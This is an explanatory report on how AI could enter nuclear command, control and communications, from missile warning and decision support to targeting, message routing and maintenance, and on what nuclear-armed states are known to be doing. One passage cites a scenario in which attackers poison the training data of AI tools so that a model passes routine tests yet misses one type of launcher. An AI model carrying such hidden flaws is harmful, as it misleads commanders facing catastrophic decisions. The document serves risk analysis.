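# AI in nuclear command and conventional operations: where it enters and what strategic theory says about it

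## What are nuclear command and control systems, and what is the AI-nuclear strategic nexus?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, procedures, facilities, equipment and links through which leaders monitor, decide on and direct nuclear forces. Nine states have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each must be able to get an order to its weapons and keep them from going off without one. All nine are also investing in military artificial intelligence (AI), much of it for conventional (non-nuclear) work such as intelligence analysis and targeting. The political scientist James Johnson calls the strategic and theoretical side of this development the "AI-nuclear strategic nexus". It includes the question of whether AI, inside or outside nuclear command, makes nuclear war more likely.

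The American system is by far the best documented, so most of the detail below comes from it. Specialists sum up its purpose as an "always/never" requirement. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) explains that the forces must always be able to carry out a presidential launch order, whatever the damage around them, and that no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without that order. These demands are in tension because a lock or a second check makes an unauthorised launch harder but also adds a point where a valid order could be held up.

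### What the system does

The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its 2020 handbook on nuclear matters, lists five functions.

| Function | What it covers | An American example |
|---|---|---|
| Situation monitoring | Collecting and assessing information on a state's own forces, other states' forces and unusual events | Infrared satellites and ground radars that detect missiles |
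| Planning | Preparing and revising options for the use of nuclear weapons | Matching a warhead's yield and accuracy to a target |
| Decision-making | Review and consultation when leaders consider using or moving nuclear weapons | The emergency conference that links the president with senior commanders |
| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to launch, stop or disable weapons, and preventing unauthorised use | The coded order that goes to launch crews |
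| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces | Software that tracks which forces are ready |

In a crisis, Cortino and Murphy caution, the functions would run together as operators fought the clock and tried to reconcile conflicting reports.

Monitoring includes attack warning, which means detecting missiles already launched, and advance warning, which means reading signs, hours to weeks ahead, that someone is preparing an attack. The US military calls attack warning "tactical warning", but *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) puts launch detection under "strategic warning". The plainer terms "attack warning" and "advance warning" avoid this confusion.

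In the United States, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, dates the first written statement of this "sole authority" to a National Security Council decision of 1948, and the Department of Defense reaffirmed the authority in 2024. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, notes that the president needs nobody's agreement and that neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers may question whether an order is legal, but the Service expects such questions to lead to consultation and perhaps a changed order more often than to a refusal.

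### One warning, from satellite to silo

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a minute-by-minute account of what would happen if Russia launched missiles at the United States. Bruce Blair was a leading expert on US nuclear command, but the timetable is his own unofficial reconstruction.

About one minute after launch, an infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust of the rising missiles. The data go immediately to several warning teams, including those at NORAD (the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America), US Strategic Command (STRATCOM, which is responsible for strategic deterrence) and the Pentagon's war room. By minute four, the NORAD and STRATCOM teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear missile threatens North America. If their confidence is medium or high, officers spend up to five minutes getting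 the president, and whichever advisers they can reach, onto a conference call. The commander of STRATCOM then has roughly one minute to describe the threat, present the options with their likely casualties, and recommend one.

The president deliberates from minute 10 to minute 17, while ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight and computers update their predictions of where the warheads will land. The president then takes about 30 seconds to tell the war room which option to execute and prove his or her identity with a code from a card the president carries. A military aide stays close by with a satchel, the "football", which reportedly holds the prepared war plans.

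The war room needs about two more minutes to format and send the order, which Blair describes as half the length of a tweet. Crews take another two minutes to authenticate it, select targets and unlock the missiles. Launch crews were also quick on the older Minuteman II. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* gives less than five minutes for the whole sequence, in which the crew heard an alarm, took down a coded message from a loudspeaker, verified it and opened a safe. On Blair's timetable, the land-based missiles start to leave their silos at minute 22, and the first Russian warheads explode between minutes 27 and 30. Submarines begin firing at around minute 35, and bombers start to release their weapons eight to twelve hours after the Russian launch.

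Other estimates are fairly close to this one, though not all are independent of it. The Congressional Research Service (2024) puts the flight time from Russia at around 30 minutes and reports that some analysts give the president less than ten minutes to decide. It also quotes Blair as saying that, after an order, land-based missiles would fire in two minutes and submarines in 15, with no way to reverse it. A missile from a submarine near the American coast might arrive in half the time of one from Russia. If every step still took as long as in Blair's account, the first warheads would land while the president was deliberating.

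Accounts differ on the order of events. In Blair's account, the president hears of the attack and receives a recommendation before the radars have confirmed what the satellite detected. Saltini and colleagues write that the US system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems detect the threat. The Department of Defense says only that two sources based on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, "help clarify" the situation and give the assessment its highest credibility. That is compatible with Blair's sequence, in which the call to the president starts on satellite data and the radar evidence arrives during the call. In either version, people assess the warning before it reaches the president. Automated displays show the event, staff confirm it by voice with the sensor sites, and the commander of NORAD judges whether the information is valid.

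The president does not have to launch within this window. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that US policy allows the president to "ride out" an attack and retaliate afterwards with the remaining forces. Analysts disagree about how much this option relieves the pressure. Critics of prompt launch point to several false warnings of attack during the Cold War, any of which could have started a nuclear war if a president had acted on it within the half hour. Defenders reply that a president would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack, and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence. The timetable is therefore best read as the fastest response that the system's builders had to make possible.

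### How large the system is, and how other states differ

Saltini and colleagues count "more than 200" systems in the American network, and Cortino and Murphy count "over 250" components. Both reports cite editions of the same briefing paper, so the figures are not independent. The current edition, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), attributes its figure of 250 only to what "some estimate", which makes it useful only as a rough indication of scale. The parts include satellites, radars, undersea cables, ordinary telephone lines, fixed command posts, and aircraft that can take over if the ground posts are lost. Engineers added them piecemeal over decades, and many are old. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion on sustaining and modernising NC3 from 2025 through 2034. According to Dumbacher, most upgrades across the nuclear modernisation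 programme replace analogue equipment with digital and do not necessarily add machine learning. She names early warning, nuclear planning and the merging of intelligence data as the likely exceptions.

GAO's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2017), from the US Congress's audit office, found that most NC3 systems also support conventional missions. Strategists call this overlap a form of entanglement. An AI tool that a headquarters buys for conventional work may therefore end up on a nuclear link without anyone having decided to put AI into nuclear command.

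Saltini and colleagues compare the systems of four other states. Russia, like the United States, runs a vast system from the Cold War, with hundreds of ground, space and airborne nodes under a single decision-maker. China's system is much simpler and has little old hardware, so China can adopt new technology faster. India has a two-tier Nuclear Command Authority, with a Political Council under the prime minister and an Executive Council that supports it. In Pakistan, the prime minister leads a National Command Authority, and a military body, the Strategic Plans Division, holds authority over nuclear matters in law and in practice. India and Pakistan both keep their command hubs close to the political centre and have less infrastructure, which raises the worry that a single attack could disable the whole system.

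For China, India and Pakistan, this outline relies on the Nautilus Institute's *Synthesis Report--NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (2019). China has been enlarging its arsenal substantially, so the description of its command system as simple may be out of date.

### The kinds of AI at issue

People use the term AI for several technologies that work differently and go wrong differently.

Rule-based automation follows instructions that a programmer wrote in advance, for example to raise an alert whenever a heat signature passes a set threshold. Computers have been part of nuclear command since the late 1950s, when the US SAGE system (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) used one of the first computer networks to connect the centres that controlled fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. Saltini and colleagues list present-day successors: software that characterises threats from sensor data,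 programs that display options and their consequences, and a system that composes the authenticated launch message once a person has decided. Rule-based automation is fairly easy to inspect because people can read the rules, but it copes badly with events that its programmers did not foresee.

In machine learning, engineers fit a statistical model to patterns in many examples instead of writing the rules themselves. The model might learn to find a missile launcher in a satellite photograph or an anomaly in a stream of radar readings. Saltini and colleagues think such methods could separate normal activity from threats much faster than current processing. Dumbacher calls good training data for early warning "a notable challenge". No one has a record of a large nuclear attack. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace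 Research Institute (SIPRI), lists bias, lack of transparency and brittleness among the limits of military AI. A brittle model works well only on data similar to its training data.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn from enormous quantities of text and produce text in return. A staff might use one to summarise intelligence reports or draft courses of action. These models are prone to "hallucinations", fluent statements that are false. OpenAI has partnered with the three US nuclear weapons laboratories so that researchers with security clearances can test its models, and Anthropic has worked with the agency that oversees the laboratories to assess its own. Saltini and colleagues count these projects among the signs that advanced AI is very probably already entering NC3. The projects are weak evidence of this, because the laboratories design and maintain warheads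 but do not run the command links.

Vehicle autonomy is the ability to navigate and act without continuous human control, and it can draw on any of the techniques above. SIPRI's example is Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. Seawater blocks most radio signals, so such a weapon would have to operate for long periods without instructions.

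### Levels of war, stability and escalation

Military thinkers divide war into three levels. The tactical level covers single engagements, such as a drone crew using image-recognition software to find a missile launcher. The operational level covers campaigns, where a headquarters might use software to schedule a month of air strikes. The strategic level covers the use or threat of force to achieve a state's political aims. A tactical tool can have a strategic effect. If the launcher carries nuclear missiles, for example, the state that owns it may conclude from the drone crew's success that its nuclear deterrent is in danger.

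SIPRI defines strategic stability in the usual way, as a situation in which no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. It depends heavily on second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. The standard example is a missile submarine that nobody can find. When two rivals both have such submarines at sea, neither can escape retaliation by striking first, so the situation is stable in this respect. Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons and the systems that support them. Anything that makes counterforce look more promising to either side weakens stability.

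Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. SIPRI distinguishes deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation, and Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, adds catalytic escalation.

Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it, as when a government losing a conventional war uses a nuclear weapon to force an end to the fighting. It is inadvertent when a state takes a step it considers harmless but its opponent considers escalatory. For instance, an air force attacking air defences might bomb a radar without knowing that the enemy also relies on it for warning of nuclear attack. Accidental escalation results from a mistake or an unauthorised act. According to Blair, STRATCOM once sent out a practice launch order as a real one during an exercise; a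 launch in response would have been accidental. In catalytic escalation, a third party provokes conflict between two others. Johnson imagines an outsider hacking a state's nuclear command system under a false flag, so that the victim mistakes the intrusion for the start of a rival's first strike.

Johnson warns that these categories overlap. A leader who orders a launch in response to a false alarm intends to launch, but the cause is an error. This overlap is part of why it is hard to assign blame to AI, since a faulty output could contribute to a decision that looks entirely deliberate from outside.

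### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "AI-nuclear strategic nexus" comes from Johnson's article, published online in October 2021. He asked how AI, especially in advanced conventional weapons, might raise the risk of inadvertent escalation between the United States and China, India and Pakistan, or the United States and Russia. He assumed that technology affects the causes of war mainly through politics and psychology, and much less through what it does on the battlefield. A weapon can therefore be destabilising before anyone fires it, because it can change what states believe about the balance of power.

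The nexus therefore covers more than the risk of a computer launching nuclear weapons. According to SIPRI, military AI could add to the danger through its use in NC3, in the vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons, and in forces that have no nuclear role. Johnson's article is mainly about AI in these non-nuclear forces.

He also argued that much of the recent discussion had dealt with technical issues at the tactical and operational levels, while the strategic and theoretical side "has received far less attention". He presented the article as a step towards closing that gap and returned to the subject in his book *AI and the Bomb*.

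## Where in the nuclear chain could AI be placed?

Engineers could put an AI tool at almost any point between the satellite that detects a missile and the crew that launches one. Saltini and colleagues describe the main stages as a loop in which warning data feed the software that supports decisions, both feed the target lists, and the results of any strike return as new intelligence. An error can follow the same path, and the harm it does depends largely on what other information the next reader can check it against and how much time they have to do so.

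Whether AI is already in the nuclear chain depends on the definition. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that automation and AI have been integral to nuclear weapons systems for decades. Andrew Fishberg, a robotics researcher at MIT, explains why such a statement may mean little in his chapter of *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025), a collection by young nuclear specialists. US law defines AI as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set. That would include a spreadsheet that fits a straight line to data, and every launch-detection system since the early Cold War. The open question is whether newer methods, chiefly machine learning, improve on software that already works.

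### Attack warning

Software has filtered warning data since the first missile-warning radars, which used automated signal processing to pick possible launches out of cluttered returns. Hays (2026) recounts in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, that by the 1970s infrared satellites also had software to tell missile plumes from background heat. Current early-warning systems still rely on fixed rules.

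A machine-learning tool could label raw infrared and radar signals as, for example, a missile, space debris or reflected sunlight, with a probability attached. Another could separate warheads from decoys. Fusion tools merge many feeds into one picture. Mishra and Reiner cite Pathfinder, which NORAD uses to combine data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that once reported through separate systems. They write that Pathfinder lets operators assess threats faster, but they give no figure for how often the merged picture is wrong.

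Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM act on these outputs. On Blair's timetable, they have about three minutes between the first detection and their report. The claimed benefits are fewer false alarms and quicker confirmation of real ones. Hays adds that clearer data could leave time for a longer conference with more people on the line. He also warns that automation could rush the process before other sensors can corroborate the first indication. The same tool could have either effect, depending on whether commanders use the minutes they gain to check the warning.

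An error at this stage spreads faster than at any other. If a team reports high confidence in a false detection, officers start calling the president. The main check is the radar evidence, because radar and infrared sensors fail for different reasons. A fusion tool, which combines data from both, could weaken that check even with every sensor in place, because officers who see a single merged confidence figure can't tell whether the radar agrees with the satellite or the software has relied mainly on one of them.

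Hays raises a related problem about newer satellites. Today's infrared satellites have passed a certification meant to ensure that they work exactly as intended, even under attack. The Pentagon is now adding larger numbers of cheaper satellites in several orbits, and some of their data could reach the nuclear warning system before anyone has decided how to certify such a network. An indication from a certified satellite might be enough by itself to wake the president. Hays asks how much weight the new satellites' lower-quality data should carry in comparison.

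### Intelligence and advance warning

Advance warning comes from analysts who compare satellite images, intercepted signals and open sources. *Left of Launch*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a likely use of machine learning in this work. A vision model could detect the movement of an adversary's mobile missile launchers and help decide where to point surveillance satellites next. Fishberg describes a broader tool that would read trade figures, news, government statements and imagery, then write an integrated report. It might, for instance, help estimate how much plutonium a North Korean reactor can produce. Analysts would use the output first, followed by the commanders who set alert levels. AI would let analysts cover more material, since no staff can study every image.

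An error here takes effect slowly but can last. Suppose a classifier mistakes a convoy of fuel trucks for missile launchers leaving their base. An analyst has time to ask for a better image or look for matching radio traffic. If nobody does, a commander may raise the readiness of the state's own forces. The other side notices and moves its real launchers, and the next batch of images shows a dispersal that the original error helped to cause.

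Missed detections are harder to notice than false alarms. Hays opens his scenario of a nuclear crisis in Europe with months of cyber attacks, including attempts to poison the data used to train AI tools. A poisoned model might pass every routine test and still overlook one type of launcher.

### Decision support for leaders

When sensors indicate a launch, existing software calculates each missile's path, likely point of impact and time remaining. Other programs check the tracks against intelligence databases to help judge whether the alert is genuine. Saltini and colleagues also describe simulation tools that let commanders test "what-if" cases. Much of this work is calculation from known quantities.

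Hays imagines AI giving advice through something like a war game running in near real time. The tool would take in warning data, the state of the forces and written intelligence, then propose courses of action and forecast the adversary's response to each. STRATCOM's staff would see the results first, then the commander, who has roughly a minute to brief the president. A well-designed tool could suggest an option that staff under pressure had overlooked. Hays suggests that displays should show the trade-offs between scenarios and leave room for diplomatic or other non-military responses, instead of offering a yes-or-no choice.

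Nobody can check a forecast of Russia's reaction to a limited nuclear strike against a comparable event, because no nuclear-armed state has ever suffered such a strike. A predicted missile impact point, by contrast, proves right or wrong within half an hour. Fishberg distinguishes tools that reduce information from tools that generate it. An officer can trace a summary back to the reports behind it, but a recommendation also contains judgements about what matters, which are harder to see. Omitted options are even harder to notice, because a president who never sees an option has no reason to ask why it is missing.

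Hays divides possible uses of AI in NC3 into high, medium and low risk. He rates crisis advice as high-risk when people under time pressure treat it as authoritative. He rates software that sorts and prioritises information in a command centre as medium-risk, because it can bias a decision without recommending anything.

### War planning and adaptive targeting

STRATCOM supplements its prepared strike options with adaptive nuclear planning, which tailors options, including limited strikes, to the specific crisis. Adaptive targeting means updating and re-ranking targets as new intelligence arrives or conditions change.

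Saltini and colleagues describe how AI could speed up targeting. The tool would take in satellite and drone imagery, reports from ground sensors, historical records and the commander's objectives. It would rank targets by threat, importance and current position, compare a new target with those already on the list, and perhaps propose a different weapon for one of them. It might also prepare the technical firing solution. Targeting officers would review the changes and approve or reject them. After a strike, images and sensor readings of the result would be added to the database, and the tool would update the ranking. This would keep the plan current as targets move. Hays sees a further use after an attack on the United States, when commanders would need to know quickly which of their own forces and links had survived.

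It is uncertain how soon any of this will happen. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review lists "adaptive nuclear planning" among the functions of NC3. Saltini and colleagues read the phrase as a move towards options that AI tools generate continuously, but the phrase alone does not establish that. Hays describes adaptive planning as something STRATCOM already does, and AI as something planners might add to it.

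A wrong entry in the database can end up in the strike order. If the software mislabels a conventional headquarters as a missile command post, the president may approve what looks like a narrow strike on nuclear forces but hits the headquarters instead. Fast distribution leaves fewer chances to catch such an error. On US warships and submarines, a shared network called CANES can pass new targeting data directly to the onboard systems that need them. This saves time and prevents copying errors, but it also removes a step at which someone might have questioned the coordinates.

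Even an accurate list of mobile launchers can add to the pressure to strike quickly. If the list shows when each launcher was last seen, anyone reading it can see that the targets will soon be somewhere else. This makes waiting look risky, when strategic stability requires that it look safe.

### Communications and message routing

After the president decides, the war room sends the coded order over many channels at once. These include satellite links and very-low-frequency transmitters at about ten fixed sites, whose signals reach submerged submarines. Navy E-6B aircraft can also relay orders if the ground stations are destroyed.

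A routing tool would use the condition of every link, including any signs of jamming, intrusion or damage, to choose a path for each message. The network would act on the choice at once, and operators would probably see it only afterwards. Saltini and colleagues think the need for AI is strong here, because people cannot reroute traffic at machine speed during an attack. Their evidence of actual plans is weaker. They expect AI in a data link that BAE Systems is developing for the US Navy, but acknowledge that the company does not mention AI when describing it.

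A routing error could not create a valid launch order by itself. Crews check the message against sealed codes, two people must act, and most US weapons also have an electronic lock, called a permissive action link, that needs its own code. Hays notes that designers added these locks partly to slow the process down, and that AI tools tuned for speed could reduce this useful delay.

The more plausible harm comes earlier, during the emergency conference. Hays worries that a network could reconfigure itself and leave out a key decision-maker, shifting authority in practice though nobody has transferred it. If the software drops the secretary of defense to keep a better link open, the president decides without that adviser and may not know why. Saltini and colleagues note, without naming an example, that some NC3 components treat a loss of communication as evidence of attack, so a silent link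 can also mislead.

### Delivery vehicles

AI in a missile, aircraft or underwater drone could steer the vehicle, choose a route around defences or recognise a target from the vehicle's own sensors. The controls act on its output directly, without a commander reading it, and only a crewed bomber has someone aboard who could step in. The attraction is that the weapon still works when jamming has cut it off from satellites and headquarters.

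An error in flight comes too late to cause a launch decision, but it usually cannot be corrected. As Hays notes, commanders can recall bombers but cannot disable a land-based missile after launch. If a vehicle such as Russia's Poseidon drone carried a nuclear weapon on patrol before any order, a navigation fault could take it into another state's waters during a crisis. CSIS suggests that machine learning could also enter much earlier, at the design stage of the next generation of ballistic missiles.

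### Maintenance, training and cyber defence

Maintenance tools use data on past breakdowns to predict which antenna or generator is likely to fail next, and engineers schedule repairs accordingly. Logistics tools make similar predictions for spare parts and crews. Software can also play the adversary in training. Hays puts all of these uses in his lowest risk band, and Mishra and Reiner list predictive maintenance and operator training among the support roles that AI already fills in NC3.

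AI used for maintenance and training can fairly be called low risk as long as people have weeks to notice a mistake. But if a tool misses a fault and a radar fails during a crisis, the warning teams lose their independent check on the satellites. Mistakes in training take effect more slowly and are harder to trace. Officers who have spent years training against a simulated opponent that always escalates after a cyber attack may come to expect the same of a real one.

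In cyber defence, by contrast, the software may act before anyone reviews its output. A tool that monitors network traffic can flag odd behaviour for an analyst or cut off the suspect machine at once. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is developing autonomous agents to defend critical networks. Automatic action lets defenders respond faster to an attacker who also uses automation, but it could isolate a genuine warning feed because its traffic looks unusual, as it might on the day of a real attack. Hays reserves his highest band for a tool that detects deception and is also connected to an automatic trigger for retaliation.

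### The "left of launch" argument

Most of these uses come well before anyone considers a launch, which is CSIS's central claim. It places the likely applications "far left" of the launch decision on a timeline, in four sectors: security and defence; intelligence and warning; modelling, simulation and data analysis; and logistics and maintenance. Public debate has focused on whether a machine should have authority to launch. CSIS also opposes giving machines that authority, but thinks the debate distracts from tools that senior leaders may not recognise as AI.

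Software that only sorts images and schedules repairs leaves the decision to people, but it can still influence what they decide. CSIS warns that the consequences of such uses for nuclear command "may be underappreciated". A president decides on the basis of a picture that many tools may have helped to compose. Fishberg makes this point about tools that summarise information, which leave the operator in full control of the decision but open to a skewed view of the situation. A human veto protects against a machine that acts on its own, but offers much less protection against a person who is sincerely convinced, on bad information, that an attack is coming.

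The reply is correct but incomplete, because distance from the decision does give some protection. A classifier's mistake on Monday has to get past several analysts before it can affect a decision on Friday. The disagreement is therefore about what those analysts do. An early position in the chain is a real safeguard if they compare the output with independent evidence, but the extra days make little difference if they mostly pass it on.

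### How linked tools pass errors on

Suppose state A is watching state B's mobile missiles during a crisis. A's image classifier mislabels six fuel trucks as missile launchers leaving their base. A second tool uses the label to direct more satellites to the area, and the classifier mislabels the same trucks in the new photographs. A language model drafts the morning summary and writes that several reports point to a dispersal. The targeting software moves the supposed launchers up its list. Later that day, a satellite detects an ambiguous heat source nearby, and the officer who has to judge it has already read the summary.

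Each tool has a modest job and only the first has misread anything, but a single piece of evidence now looks like several. Suppose, using invented numbers, that A's analysts begin with a 1 per cent probability that B is preparing to attack, and that a report of dispersal is five times as likely if B is preparing as if it is not. One report raises the probability to about 5 per cent, and three independent reports would raise it to about 56 per cent. If all three reports descend from the same misread trucks, the probability should stay at about 5 per cent, but an officer who takes them to be independent will think B is more likely than not preparing to attack.

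This can happen even if every tool has a low error rate, so testing each tool alone would not reveal the problem. A partial remedy is to attach to every output a record of the sensor readings behind it, but someone then has to read that record. Linking tools can also help expose mistakes, as the second tool might have done here if it had looked for radio traffic or radar images instead of more photographs. Alliances make the chain longer. Hays warns that AI tools could spread one ally's false positive to the others, or behave unpredictably when allies' data conflict.

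### The engineering case for and against

Fishberg sorts possible tools into six levels, adapted from a standard scale for self-driving cars. Level 0 is the classical signal processing that warning systems have always used. Level 1 applies machine learning to the same numerical sensor data. Level 2 tools summarise information, and level 3 tools recommend strategies. Level 4 combines all of these in one system whose proposals a person approves, and level 5 needs no human approval.

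The case for adoption is strongest at level 1. Deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, does well at recognising complicated patterns that people struggle to write rules for by hand, such as objects in photographs or acoustic signatures. Level 1 tools also work with measurable quantities, so engineers may be able to prove things about them through formal verification. They write a mathematical model of the system and a precise requirement, then prove that the requirement always holds within the model. For a warning tool, the requirement might be that no signal below a certain strength ever produces a launch label. Verification also makes changes easier, because engineers who replace a sensor need to show only that the new one meets the model's assumptions, without testing the whole system again.

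Fishberg warns that this method's guarantee is only as good as the model and the requirement. For example, a proof that covers every modelled reflection of sunlight gives no protection against other reflections. Neural network certification is also a young field with many open questions.

Testing cannot establish how reliable a system is when failures are rare. Human driving carries a risk of death of roughly one in a million per hour. Proving from driving data alone that an autonomous car is a thousand times safer would take about a billion hours, or more than 110,000 years, and any change to the system restarts the count. A national warning system is harder to test than a car because there is no fleet of them to observe. By a common statistical rule of thumb, ten years without a false alarm would show only that the true rate is probably below about one in three years. Simulated attacks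 provide more examples, but a model can learn the quirks of the simulator instead of the features of a real attack. The usual measure of risk, which multiplies the chance of a failure by the harm it would cause, doesn't help much either. Fishberg observes that this product stops being informative when the chance is practically nil and the harm is catastrophic without limit.

From level 2 upwards, the requirements are hard to state. Nobody can write down what an unbiased summary of a crisis would be. Fishberg cites a mathematical result showing that even simple labels cannot be fair in every sense at once. If a tool watches two countries, one of which moves its launchers every week and the other hardly ever, it cannot have equal miss rates, equal false-alarm rates and equally trustworthy alerts for both unless it is perfect. Someone has to choose which of these to give up, and the officer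 reading the alert may not know what they chose. Fishberg concludes that confidence in tools at these levels is rightly low for now. He suggests using competing analyses and independent audits, as intelligence staffs do to guard against human bias.

Hays is similarly cautious but focuses on institutions. Commanders need to understand why a tool gives a particular assessment, but proprietary software and heavy compartmentalisation make that harder. Every AI component also gives an attacker something new to deceive. Hays prefers a system that loses functions gradually under attack to a faster one that might fail all at once. He still supports AI for tasks such as data fusion and restoring damaged communications, if testing is rigorous and people still make the decisions.

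Equations and fixed rules do several jobs in the nuclear chain as well as machine learning, or better. A missile in ballistic flight follows known equations, so a learned model would add little to predicting where it will land. Message formats and authentication codes are either correct or incorrect, so fixed rules can check them. A fixed threshold also gives the same answer to the same signal every time, and Mishra and Reiner write that security planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent and predictable. Fixed rules do poorly with untidy material such as photographs of camouflaged vehicles. Without machine learning, this material would often go unexamined because analysts don't have time to look at it.

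Engineers can prove the most about tools close to the sensors, where an error may reach the president in minutes, and the least about tools that summarise and advise. Some of these advisory tools are used far enough before a launch ("left of launch") to escape close scrutiny.

### Ranking the placements

The risk depends on more than where AI sits in the chain. Hays puts routine monitoring of the warning sensors in his lowest risk band, but he puts threat assessment from the same sensors in his highest when an opaque model drives the decision to launch. The ranking below is a judgement about tools that leave the launch decision to people. It is based mainly on how directly an error could affect that decision, and the times in minutes come from Blair's timetable for a Russian attack.

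| Rank | Place | How an error could reach a launch decision | Time for a person to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attack warning | A false detection starts the emergency conference | About 3 minutes before the first report; radar evidence may follow while the president deliberates |
| 2 | Decision support | A bad forecast or a missing option goes straight to the president | About 1 minute of briefing and 7 of deliberation; longer if no missiles are in flight |
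| 3 | Adaptive targeting | A wrong target enters an option that the president may choose | Minutes under attack; hours or days in a slower crisis |
| 4 | Communications | A dropped link removes an adviser or delays a report | Seconds to minutes |
| 5 | Cyber defence | An automatic block hides a real warning or cuts a link | Seconds if the software acts first |
| 6 | Intelligence and advance warning | A mistaken report changes beliefs and alert levels before the decision | Hours to weeks |
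| 7 | Maintenance, logistics, simulation and training | A hidden fault or a bad habit shows itself in a crisis | Days to years |
| 8 | Delivery vehicles | The error usually follows the decision, though an accident on patrol could provoke one | None for a missile in flight |

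## What are the nuclear-armed states known to be doing?

No nuclear-armed state has published a list of the AI tools in its nuclear command system. The public evidence consists of speeches, testimony, contracts, a few weapons and a lot of inference. A demonstrated system is the best evidence. A budget or contract shows that a government is paying for something, but not that it works. An official statement shows what a government wants people to believe, and an outside inference shows only what a state might plausibly do. Only the United States has a substantial public record, and nothing in it clearly places machine learning between a missile warning and the president's decision.

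| State | Best public evidence of AI or automation in nuclear forces | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| United States | STRATCOM's plans for decision-support tools and for AI in the cyber defence of NC3 | Official statements, with some funding for cyber defence |
| Russia | Perimeter, a Cold War system for retaliating after the loss of the leadership; the Poseidon drone | Former officers' accounts, official statements and an announced test |
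| China | A growing warning network that could use AI | Outside inference |
| France, United Kingdom | Nothing reliable on adoption | None |
| India | AI in the management systems of nuclear-capable warships | Outside inference, from a second-hand report |
| Pakistan | Diplomatic warnings about AI in nuclear weapons | Official statement of policy, with nothing on adoption |
| Israel | Nothing reliable; its known AI targeting tools are conventional | None |
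| North Korea | A 2022 law that calls for "automatic" retaliation | Official statement, with nothing on the technology |

### The United States

The fullest American statements come from General Anthony Cotton, who commanded STRATCOM until 2025. In *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*, Cotton (2024) announced that the command was developing AI-enabled, "human-led" decision-support tools for complex, urgent situations. He didn't name a tool, a supplier or a delivery date. He said the command was not ready because staff still entered data by hand, the data came in incompatible formats, and approval to run new systems on military networks took a long time. He also asked for research into how errors might cascade between AI models, and into the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes". Commanders have reason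 to advertise progress, so his complaints about readiness are probably better evidence than his announcement.

In March 2025 Cotton gave the Senate a written statement that included a section on NC3 cybersecurity and AI. The only project he named in that section was the Cyber Instrumentation Pilot, which Congress had ordered. The pilot is meant to give NC3 sites and platforms a common way to monitor their networks, whatever hardware they use. He also wrote that STRATCOM would use AI to speed up human decision-making but needed data scientists, and that new digital engineering tools could help "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". STRATCOM had therefore presumably not adopted the technology widely by then.

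Cotton also reported that STRATCOM had issued three formal statements of what future NC3 systems must be able to do and expected to issue six more that year. If the Pentagon wanted to require AI in nuclear command, these statements would be a natural place to do it. His public summary mentions interoperability, adaptability and assured control under all conditions, but not AI, though the full documents may be more specific.

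His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has added little in public. In *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, written for his nomination hearing in October 2025, he promised to explore "all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" for NC3, the same words Cotton had used a year earlier. He was more concrete about cybersecurity, reporting great progress over two years, thanks partly to dedicated funding from Congress. *STRATCOM* (Salem, 2026) reports that he told a conference in August 2026 that the Pentagon was modernising NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems. He listed these as two tasks among several and did not say that AI would be integrated into NC3.

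STRATCOM's overall operations budget does not show how much goes to AI. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), Congress provided $593.8 million for those operations in fiscal year 2026, and the armed services pay for other nuclear capabilities from their own budgets.

Outside specialists mostly agree that adoption is at an early stage. Hays writes that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. He adds that the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System, which uses AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and striking it, has no formal role in nuclear operations. In an interview with War on the Rocks (2026), the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp judged that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional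 operations and office work. As an example of continuing nuclear work, they cited NC3 cybersecurity, where Cotton also named a project and Correll mentioned money.

Pathfinder, NORAD's AI-assisted tool for merging sensor data, is the best candidate for a demonstrated system. It brings AI into a command with a central role in attack warning. But NORAD also watches for aircraft and cruise missiles, so Pathfinder's existence alone does not show that machine-learning output goes into the confidence report that starts the president's conference call.

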